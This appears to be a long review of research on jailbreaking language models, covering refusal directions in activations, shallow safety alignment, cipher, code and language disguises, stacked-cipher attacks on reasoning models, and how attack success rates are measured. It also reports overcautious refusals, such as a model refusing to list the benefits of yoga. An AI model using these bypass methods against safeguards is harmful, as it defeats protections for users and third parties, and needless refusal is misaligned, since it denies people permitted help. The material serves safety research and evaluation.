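When a model answers a harmful request, its behaviour alone can't show whether it recognised the harm. If the model is open, researchers can look for signs of recognition in its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A token's activations at a given layer specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in that space that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.

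Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean activation on harmful instructions} - \text{mean activation on harmless instructions}$$

They repeated this for every layer and for several token positions after the instruction, then chose the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. To remove the direction from an activation $h$, they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

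$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In a made-up model with only two numbers per token, suppose the harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). The difference is (3, 0), so the refusal direction runs along the first number. Removing it changes an activation of (5, 3) to (0, 3), and adding it changes (1, 1) to (4, 1).

Removing the direction at every layer and token greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in the real models. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The two tests show that the direction helps cause refusal.

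According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. It found a different direction for each group, but adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

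Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction in base models, which have had no safety training. Safety training may therefore use a distinction that the model already learned from ordinary text. If so, a model that fails to refuse does not necessarily lack the relevant knowledge of harm. But a direction calculated from harmful and harmless instructions could represent harmfulness, the tendency to refuse, or a mixture.

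### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's text. The model has access to the whole request at both points, so any difference must come from what it does with the request as it processes the added tokens.

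At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests it answered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that activations at the earlier position reflect harmfulness, while those at the later position reflect whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

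They then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to bake a cake, the answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the answer was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". That "No" meant that a bomb could not cause harm, which makes sense if the refusal direction mainly makes words of refusal more likely.

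One reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The team agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by favouring the word "No", and said it was worth studying whether models represent the idea of declining at all. The objection also weakens the cake test, because such a direction could hardly have changed the answer to "Certainly", whether or not it changed the model's assessment of harm.

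Zhao and colleagues found that, for some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. This is the clearest internal evidence that a model can recognise harm and answer anyway. A safeguard based on this finding uses the harmfulness signal directly. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text. Persuasive prompts are in ordinary language, so the result may not hold for encoded ones.

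Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, got a less favourable result for this view. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models. In most of the models, the effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop didn't clearly predict success. They first measured the signal at the end of the prompt. Because the signal there may partly reflect refusal, they repeated the analysis with an average over all the tokens. They excluded Wei and colleagues' Base64 and ROT13 prompts.

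Their results suggest that different jailbreaks have something in common. The team calculated the average change in activations that each kind of jailbreak caused, then subtracted it while the model answered other jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Qwen1.5 14B, this stopped nearly all of them, whereas subtracting a random direction left 61% working. The method worked both on jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues had attributed to mismatched generalization and on those they had attributed to competing objectives. The two mechanisms may therefore produce a similar change inside the model.

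### The first words of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B.

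Base models have read enough text to continue an apology appropriately. Safety training can therefore succeed by making an apology more likely at the start, without doing much to the rest of the reply. To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models at each position $k$ of a harmful answer:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

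Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The result, the KL divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

As this view predicts, chat models gave harmful answers more often when researchers supplied the first few tokens of one. The rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as researchers supplied more tokens. The request was still there in plain English, so any harm the models had recognised at the start remained visible.

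Qi and colleagues blame the training data. Human writers don't normally produce examples in which a model starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology seldom gets far enough into a harmful answer for training to penalise it. When the team added examples in which the model begins a harmful answer and then refuses, models became more resistant to several kinds of attack.

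Two papers from 2026 also connect refusal with the form of the reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* shows that a short opening cue can make a base version of Olmo 3 refuse a safe request or answer an unsafe one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter.

An instruction to answer in Base64, a table or a language game likewise replaces the usual opening. This may be why Wei and colleagues' encoded replies made such a difference, but this is an inference, since none of Qi and colleagues' tests described here used encoded text. This account also doesn't explain how the model would choose its first word if the request were encoded but it could reply in English.

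### Refusal in other languages

Translation replaces the words of a request but keeps its meaning, and it is easier to study than encoding because models read many languages well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. They calculated a refusal direction from the English requests alone, then removed it while models processed requests in the other languages. Refusals fell sharply in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked nearly as well. When one of these was removed, models answered about 90% or more of the harmful requests in most languages.

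Removing the English refusal direction also substantially reduced refusals in Japanese, so refusal seems to depend on one mechanism that many languages share. Even before any intervention, though, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests were less distinct outside English, so the shared mechanism received a weaker signal to refuse.

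Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the work to three languages with less training data, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The last two columns of the table give the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The separation score measures how distinct the activations for harmful and harmless requests are, and a higher score means they are more distinct:

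| Language | Separation | Normal model | English refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

English had a separation score of 0.356, and the model answered 4.9% of the English requests. The model refused much less in languages where harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart inside it. Adding the English direction restored about half of the refusals in Tajik and Bashkir, so the shared mechanism still partly worked in both. But directions calculated from Tajik or Bashkir requests had little reliable effect in any language, including their own. Wang and colleagues' result seems to hold only in languages where safety training has already been effective.

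These results are evidence against the idea that refusal itself is specific to a language. They are also evidence against the idea that models usually recognise the harm and answer anyway, at least for requests in languages they handle poorly. A model that interprets Tajik less accurately than English may have less information about what the user wants.

### The reply from the format view

Nearly all of this internal evidence comes from requests in readable language. A defender of the format view can accept that persuasion and role play leave the harmfulness signal intact but deny that ciphers or program code do. *How Alignment Routes* gives this reply some support, since it found that a cipher sharply weakened the signal.

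*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between disguised requests and other jailbreaks. It measured harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three successful jailbreaks. A role-play prompt left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal, as the rival view predicts. A method that rewrites the request in other words did the reverse. When the request was hidden in program code, both signals were weak, and the activations resembled those for harmless prompts. As far as these measurements can show, the models hadn't recognised the hidden request as harmful before they began to answer.

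During the reply, both signals became about as strong for role play and rewriting as they were for ordinary harmful answers. A weaker harmfulness signal also appeared for requests hidden in code. The models may have recognised the harm only as they wrote the answer. If safety training mainly affects the opening words, as Qi and colleagues argue, that would be too late to produce a refusal. The models would then have started answering for the reason the format view gives, and continued because their safety training was shallow.

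The information may be present even when the signal is weak, because Chua and colleagues calculated their prompt directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and a model might represent the harmfulness of a program differently. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how easily such measurements can mislead. Its team tried to explain the results for lookalike letters by training a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. They withdrew the explanation after finding that they had scored the probe on the same requests they used to train it, and that it could recognise those requests individually.

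Evidence from new languages also favours the format view. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, fine-tuned copies of a small Llama 3 model on harmless instructions in a language it couldn't previously use. One copy learned Newari, spoken in Nepal, and another learned Newari with the letters of each word reversed. A third learned English written in Devanagari letters, which is in effect a substitution cipher. They then tested each copy on 100 harmful requests:

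| Language learned | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32% | 44% |
| Reversed Newari | 28% | 65% |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32% | 59% |

Each copy of the model had learned to answer in the new language more reliably than it refused in it. For the two forms of Newari, Upadhayay and Behzadan estimated which tokens were most probable at each layer as the model wrote its reply. The late layers gave more probability to English tokens during safe replies and shifted towards the new language during unsafe ones. The researchers infer that the safeguards depend on English. The rival view can explain the same pattern, because a model that has learned to reply in reversed Newari has also learned not to begin with "I cannot".

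*SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five models refused far fewer requests for malicious code when the request was laid out as a technical specification, even when it kept the most revealing words and the harm was still obvious. It also found that the models' activations shifted towards those associated with writing code.

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing by fine-tuning models so that harmful requests would activate the signals for both together, in the prompt and again during the reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by more than three quarters. The fine-tuning also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

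## Whether more capable models are safer against disguised requests

More capable models read unusual text better, but researchers disagree about whether this makes them safer against disguised requests. Wei and colleagues argue that each new ability gives attackers another form of input that safety training has missed. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that better reasoning makes a model safer. A model that can work out what a disguised request means can also consider whether to answer it.

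### Abilities that outrun safety training

When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was lower because it mostly couldn't read the requests, not because it was safer. It gave unclear replies to 91% of them and also failed on a harmless Base64 prompt, while GPT-4 gave no unclear replies.

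GPT-4 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 Turbo when only GPT-4 could understand the form of the prompt, but harder to jailbreak with role play in plain English, which both models could understand. Three popular role-play prompts got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 78% to 97% of requests, and from GPT-4 on 50% to 75%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone won't solve the problem, since nothing guarantees that refusals will generalize as widely as abilities. For example, they suggested that GPT-5 might reliably follow requests encoded in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't.

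Long and colleagues tested their language games on several sizes of the same models, which makes the comparison somewhat cleaner. The sizes in this table are in billions of parameters, and the figures are attack success rates on SALAD-Bench:

| Game | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubbi Dubbi | 20% | 23% | 59% | 72% | 11% | 68% |
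| Leetspeak | 38% | 40% | 33% | 25% | 18% | 43% |
| Put "-2-" before even-numbered letters | 49% | 28% | 19% | 89% | 25% | 80% |
| Use similar-looking symbols | 42% | 64% | 76% | 75% | 22% | 25% |
| Average of all twelve games | 32% | 46% | 52% | 71% | 28% | 66% |

The larger Llama model gave harmful answers more often than the smaller one in all twelve games. The largest Qwen model gave them more often than the smallest in eleven, although the rate sometimes fell at intermediate sizes before it rose.

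Leetspeak was the exception. Its success rate fell from 38% to 25% between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 55% to 36% on AdvBench. Leetspeak is common online, so perhaps even the smallest Qwen model could read it, and the larger ones could improve only at refusing. But the success rate rose on Llama, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

These rates don't show how often each model refused, because irrelevant replies also counted as failures. Larger models generally follow instructions better, so some of the rise may come from the prompts' instructions not to refuse.

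The small models resisted many of the original games because they couldn't play them, so their low average attack success rates aren't reassuring either. When GPT-4o devised games to suit each model, the attacks succeeded on 99% of AdvBench for Qwen2.5 7B and 91% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 93% and 96% for the largest Qwen and Llama models.

### Reasoning about the decoded request

Ordinary safety training gives a model examples of good replies and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to teach its o-series reasoning models the rules themselves. The method starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. This model receives prompts along with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and produces its reasoning and an answer for each. Another model, which is also given the policy, filters out the poor examples.

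OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn to recall the rules and apply them in its reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards it for doing this well.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13. The user told o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its hidden reasoning, o1 decoded the message, a question about taking payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. The reasoning also included the observation that the user seemed to be using the code to get around the policy, and o1 refused. On standard tests, o1 balanced refusing jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

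OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the safety data. If a model trained to refuse requests using only plain-English examples also refused the same requests in cipher, its refusals couldn't depend only on the format of the prompt. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show that this happened. It includes one example in a well-known cipher, but no success rate for encoded requests and no description of the formats in the safety data.

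Even a clear result of that kind wouldn't rule out the format view. In the ROT13 example, o1 wrote the request out in English before refusing it, so its refusals could still be tied to English text, now in its reasoning instead of the user's prompt. Even so, this would be a large improvement in practice. A developer wouldn't need to train the model to refuse in every format, as long as it translated each request into English before deciding what to do.

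Translation is also the main difference from the fine-tuning experiments in which Long and colleagues taught Llama to refuse in one game at a time. Their model had no separate reasoning stage, and the test prompts included an instruction not to translate, so those experiments can't show how far refusals would spread in a model that first works out what the user wants.

Refusals can also generalize without explicit reasoning, at least between natural languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training in many languages carried over to 16 languages left out of that training. The variety of the training data may matter as well as the method, but generalizing to a natural language that appeared in pretraining is much easier than generalizing to an invented spelling.

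*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* compares the two kinds of training more directly. It found that training a model simply to refuse led it to rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training it to reason about the safety of each request, using written guidelines, made it considerably better at resisting unfamiliar jailbreaks.

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* argues that models with ordinary refusal training already know enough to resist such jailbreaks, but don't use this knowledge consistently. When the researchers sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the best, safety improved as the number of samples grew. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. A model that refused one time in ten purely at random would produce at least one refusal in 20 replies with probability

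$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

### Between reading and judging

The two sides could both be right about different stages of a model's development. As with layered disguises, a request succeeds only if the model both understands it and then answers. Greater capability should make a model better at understanding disguised requests and at refusing the harmful ones it understands, but not necessarily at the same time. Take three made-up models:

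| Model | Understands | Refuses once understood | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to decode | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Decodes but judges poorly | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Decodes and judges well | 98% | 95% | 5% |

On this account, jailbreak success rates rise as models get better at decoding disguised requests, then fall as they get better at detecting harm in the decoded text. A low rate could mean either that a model can't decode the requests or that it recognizes them as harmful, so researchers need to measure comprehension separately.

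In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first built CipherBench, which tests how well models decode 20 harmless sentences in ten ciphers. Four of the ciphers were common, three were less common and three were invented by the researchers. On average, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 45% of the texts in common ciphers, 25% in less common ones and 16% in the invented ones. These averages include versions of the sentences with random characters in place of the real ones. The models did about 23 percentage points worse on those versions, so they were evidently relying partly on what English sentences usually look like.

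The team then gave four models 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, adding a sentence to each that nudged the model toward a harmful answer. Each cell of this table shows the share of requests the model decoded, then the share that received a harmful answer:

| Form of the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | – / 66% | – / 48% | – / 8% | – / 0% |
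| Base64 | 0% / 16% | 78% / 44% | 86% / 46% | 100% / 10% |
| Leetspeak | 6% / 72% | 72% / 44% | 92% / 48% | 92% / 24% |
| ROT13 | 0% / 6% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 2% | 98% / 24% |
| New word-substitution code | 90% / 88% | 82% / 54% | 92% / 66% | 98% / 40% |

With Base64, harmful answers rose and then fell as models became more capable, as expected. The smallest model couldn't decode the requests and seldom gave a harmful answer. The two mid-sized models usually decoded them and often gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o decoded all of them but answered only 10%. Across three generations of OpenAI models, the rate of harmful answers went from 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34% on GPT-4 and 10% on GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o figure comes from different requests and prompts.

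Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers slightly more often to requests in plain English than to requests in Base64, so the encoding didn't help bypass its refusals. The middle of the curve is high partly because it was easy to get harmful answers from this model however the request was written. Base64 raised the rate only for Gemini and GPT-4o.

For the new code, Handa and colleagues replaced some words and gave the model a key, and all four models decoded it well. They observe that when two models decode equally well, the larger one tends to be safer, and GPT-4o did give the fewest harmful answers. But compared with plain English, as before, the code raised the rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points on GPT-4o and 58 on Gemini, the two models that were safest without it, and by only 22 on the small Llama and 6 on the large one.

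GPT-4o could read Base64 and the new code about equally well, yet it gave harmful answers to four times as many requests in the new code as in Base64. Handa and colleagues think developers had added the common encodings to their safety training. If they are right, then, as the format view would predict, the Base64 curve fell because developers patched a known gap rather than because the models' judgement improved.

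Still, GPT-4o gave no harmful answer to 60% of the requests in a code that the team had just invented. It decoded nearly all of the requests, so it presumably refused most of that 60%. The key to the code may have helped GPT-4o refuse, because it listed the original words beside their substitutes and so left some alarming words visible.

Another test shows that the models' judgements depended on the content of the coded text. Handa and colleagues rewrote the 50 requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, such as by asking how to neutralise a poison. Wrongful refusals were most common in the ciphers the models decoded best, reaching 16% for Gemini with the new code. The models had decoded the words and were responding to them, sometimes without sufficiently considering what the sentence meant.

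Some results in the table don't fit the curve. The small Llama decoded only 6% of the leetspeak requests but gave harmful answers to 72%. Handa and colleagues suggest that models can infer a request from a partial reading, so a strict test of decoding, which requires them to copy the request out correctly, underestimates how often they understand it.

### Harder disguises for stronger models

The relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability differs for each disguise, because a harder cipher takes more ability to read. An attacker facing a stronger model can therefore switch to a harder cipher. Even if a more capable model is safer against every disguise that existed when developers trained it, it may be no safer against new ones.

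Handa and colleagues saw something like this when they applied two ciphers to the same request. Only GPT-4o could decode many of the doubly encoded requests. Its highest rate of harmful answers rose from 40% with one cipher to 78% with two, while the highest rates for the other three models fell. With the most successful combination, GPT-4o decoded 92% of the requests, nearly as many as with one cipher, but refused them much less often.

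Huang and colleagues adjusted the difficulty more finely, using random codes that they taught to each model in the prompt. They could make a code harder by changing more letters of the alphabet or by replacing letters with longer strings of digits. Models usually recognised and refused requests in very easy codes, and gave gibberish or unhelpful replies when the code was very hard. Attacks worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty, and attacks on stronger models generally required harder codes.

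The table compares codes chosen to suit each model with 11 published encodings, using 320 requests from HarmBench. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked:

| Model | Any of 11 published encodings | Random codes suited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 64.1% |
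| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 59.1% |

The random codes had between 20 and 40 attempts per request, so the two columns don't compare the methods fairly. Comparing models within each column is more useful. As Anthropic's models became more capable, from Haiku to Opus to 3.5 Sonnet, the published encodings became less effective, but the codes suited to each model worked about equally well on all three. Anthropic's progress against familiar encodings gave little protection against codes that its newest model was only just able to learn.

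OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to the published encodings and slightly less vulnerable to the random codes. Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are "more severely jailbroken", but their main results support this only weakly. The conclusion relies on a smaller test with 35 requests, in which the most capable model in a family had the highest peak. They also argue that a stronger model's harmful answers would draw on more knowledge, but this concerns the accuracy of jailbroken answers, not how often models refuse.

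In that test, Google's Gemini models gave harmful answers more often as the code got easier, right down to the easiest settings. They seem never to have understood the code well enough to refuse reliably, so the rate of harmful answers kept rising instead of peaking and then falling.

Huang and colleagues propose that the peak on the other models occurs because hard codes overload them. A model has to translate the request, compose an answer, encode it and check for harm with limited computation, so a harder code leaves less computation for the check. In support, they show that models also did worse on coded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as the codes became harder.

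The overload explanation attributes failures to refuse to the effort of processing the text, whereas mismatched generalization attributes them to the text's unfamiliarity. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations very well. An easy code changes only a few letters, so the text takes less effort to process and also looks more like the English in ordinary safety data. Both explanations therefore predict more refusals for easy codes. A better test would compare two codes that are equally unfamiliar but differ in difficulty. The result for GPT-4o with two ciphers somewhat favors overload, since the model understood the text but refused less, although two ciphers also make a text less familiar than one does.

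If overload is the problem, reasoning models should have an advantage, because they can decode a request before judging it. Early evidence was mixed. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, especially to requests encoded as mathematics. The database-style queries of Zou and colleagues had also succeeded on o1 half the time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, expected OpenAI's method to work against most jailbreaks of the time. But he pointed out that attackers had designed the jailbreaks OpenAI tested to work on models without deliberative alignment, and he warned developers to expect new ones that target the model's reasoning.

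*Three Minds, One Legend* (Anh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind that stacks several ciphers to overwhelm the model's reasoning. The attack varies their number, order and combination so that developers can't simply train against one pattern. The team tested it on DeepSeek-R1, a Claude Sonnet model and OpenAI's o4-mini. On o4-mini it succeeded 85.6% of the time, 17.2 points more than the best earlier method they compared it with.

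OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series models, which include o4-mini. A reasoning stage and a written policy evidently didn't make o4-mini safe against a disguise designed to exploit them. The success rate alone doesn't show why. If the model never stated the request plainly in its reasoning, it may have had no English text to check against the policy. If it did state the request plainly and answered anyway, unfamiliar text or a failure to understand couldn't explain the result, and researchers would need to examine how the model applied the policy.

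Reasoning helps a model decode disguised requests as well as judge them. OpenAI's o1 could decode rare ciphers that GPT-4 could not, and newer models can learn invented ciphers from the prompt alone. Better reasoning therefore increases the number of disguises a model can read. Whether attacks succeed less often depends on how reliably the model also uses its reasoning to judge the requests it decodes.

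Developers seem to differ a good deal in how well their models refuse disguised requests. In the cipher experiment by Li, Sovrano and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet read the cipher well but answered far fewer of the harmful requests than Gemini 3 Flash. Claude comes closer than any of the 2024 models to the last stage of the curve, although it still answered harmful requests more often in cipher than in plain English.

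## What success rates measure and how useful the answers are

Attack success rates of 60% in one experiment and 30% in another don't show which model refuses more reliably. The researchers may have used different requests, judged the replies by different standards or allowed different numbers of attempts. With disguised requests, they also have to decide how to count replies from a model that misread the request. Even a rate that measures refusal well doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

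### Requests and judges

Some test sets contain requests that a model has little reason to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. All were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, so some of the successes counted on this set are proper answers to acceptable requests.

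The choice of test set affects the measured success rate even when the model and jailbreaks are the same. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) applied the same nine kinds of jailbreak to requests from two common test sets and sent them to Qwen2.5-7B. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of the requests from one set and 42.8% from the other. Adjusting for subject matter reduced the difference to 11.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

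A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the replies. Bin Safi had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, harmful answers and gibberish, using the same written instructions. The share they counted as harmful answers ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On 900 replies from another model, Llama-3.1-8B found no harmful answers, while Claude Opus 5 found 179. Llama still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of those replies, because most were refusals that both recognised. Llama and the other small judges classified most of the harmful answers as evasions. Many of the jailbreaks had presented the request as fiction or history, and the instructions listed fiction among the signs of an evasive reply.

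Similarly, *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models.

Judges also count harmless replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance. The test was unusually hard because it left out the plain refusals that the first judge had already recognised, so the four judges would probably do better on the full set of replies.

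Using the same judge throughout doesn't make a comparison fair, because its errors may differ between models or disguises. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless replies, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true success rate is 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured success rate is 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ for the first model, and $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ for the second.

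Replies to encoded requests are especially hard to score. When Bin Safi tested 100 such requests, the eight judges counted anywhere from 49 to 100 of the replies as something other than a refusal. By the reference judge's count, the attack succeeded 99 times if success means avoiding a refusal, but never if it means getting a harmful answer. The judges' instructions had no category for a garbled decoding.

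### Counting muddled replies

Wei and colleagues did give muddled replies a category of their own, so readers can recalculate their rates. These are GPT-4's results for the 32 requests in two encodings:

| Encoding | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, of all replies | Harmful, of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 11 | 21 | 0 | 34% | 34% |
| ROT13 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 16% | 42% |

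ROT13 looks much less effective than Base64 if the unclear replies count as failures, and somewhat more effective if they are left out. The first method gives what an attacker would have got from GPT-4 at the time, five answers from 32 requests. The second is closer to a measure of refusal, but its 42% rate is based on only twelve clear replies and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 68%. If GPT-4 had also understood the other 20 requests, the rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 78%.

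Yuan and colleagues also counted invalid replies in the denominator, but they did not publish an unsafety rate for ciphers in which a model produced almost no valid output. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no valid replies in Morse code, so their results leave that rate blank, while Wei and colleagues' method would have given a rate near zero. Including such near-zero rates in an average across ciphers, instead of leaving them out, would make GPT-3.5 Turbo look safer.

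### One attempt or many

Some researchers send each request once, while others let the attacker try repeatedly and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each of five independent attempts, the chance that it works at least once is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. The same model and disguise can therefore have a success rate of 20% in a paper that counts single attempts and 67% in one that counts any success in five.

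Readers can't use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because some requests are easier than others. Suppose that half the requests succeed on 40% of attempts and the rest never do. The average for one attempt is still 20%, but the rate after five attempts is only 46%.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 replies per request and keeping the most promising one, while the 31% came from generating only one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

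They also sent the 160 doubtful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with settings that made the replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts per request, though with a different judge. Much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts. The random codes that Huang and colleagues tried 20 to 40 times per request also need to be compared with an equal number of attempts in plain English.

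Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, there is a 64% chance that it will flag at least one in a batch of 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, a method that makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any method before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

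Success rates over a single attempt show how consistently a model refuses better than rates over many attempts, which are more useful for judging whether a persistent attacker will get through, provided that someone has checked the successes.

### Answers that are harmful but poor

Most success rates don't measure the quality of the answers. To Wei and colleagues, jailbroken answers often seemed informative and accurate, but they didn't score them for either. Souly, Lu and colleagues did score answers for quality in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and were much less impressed. When they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

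Their test, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and scores each reply by its content:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal sets the first factor to zero. Otherwise, a language model grades the reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and each grade is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply graded 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5.

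The team compared StrongREJECT and several earlier measures with human grades for 1,361 replies. A common method, which counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

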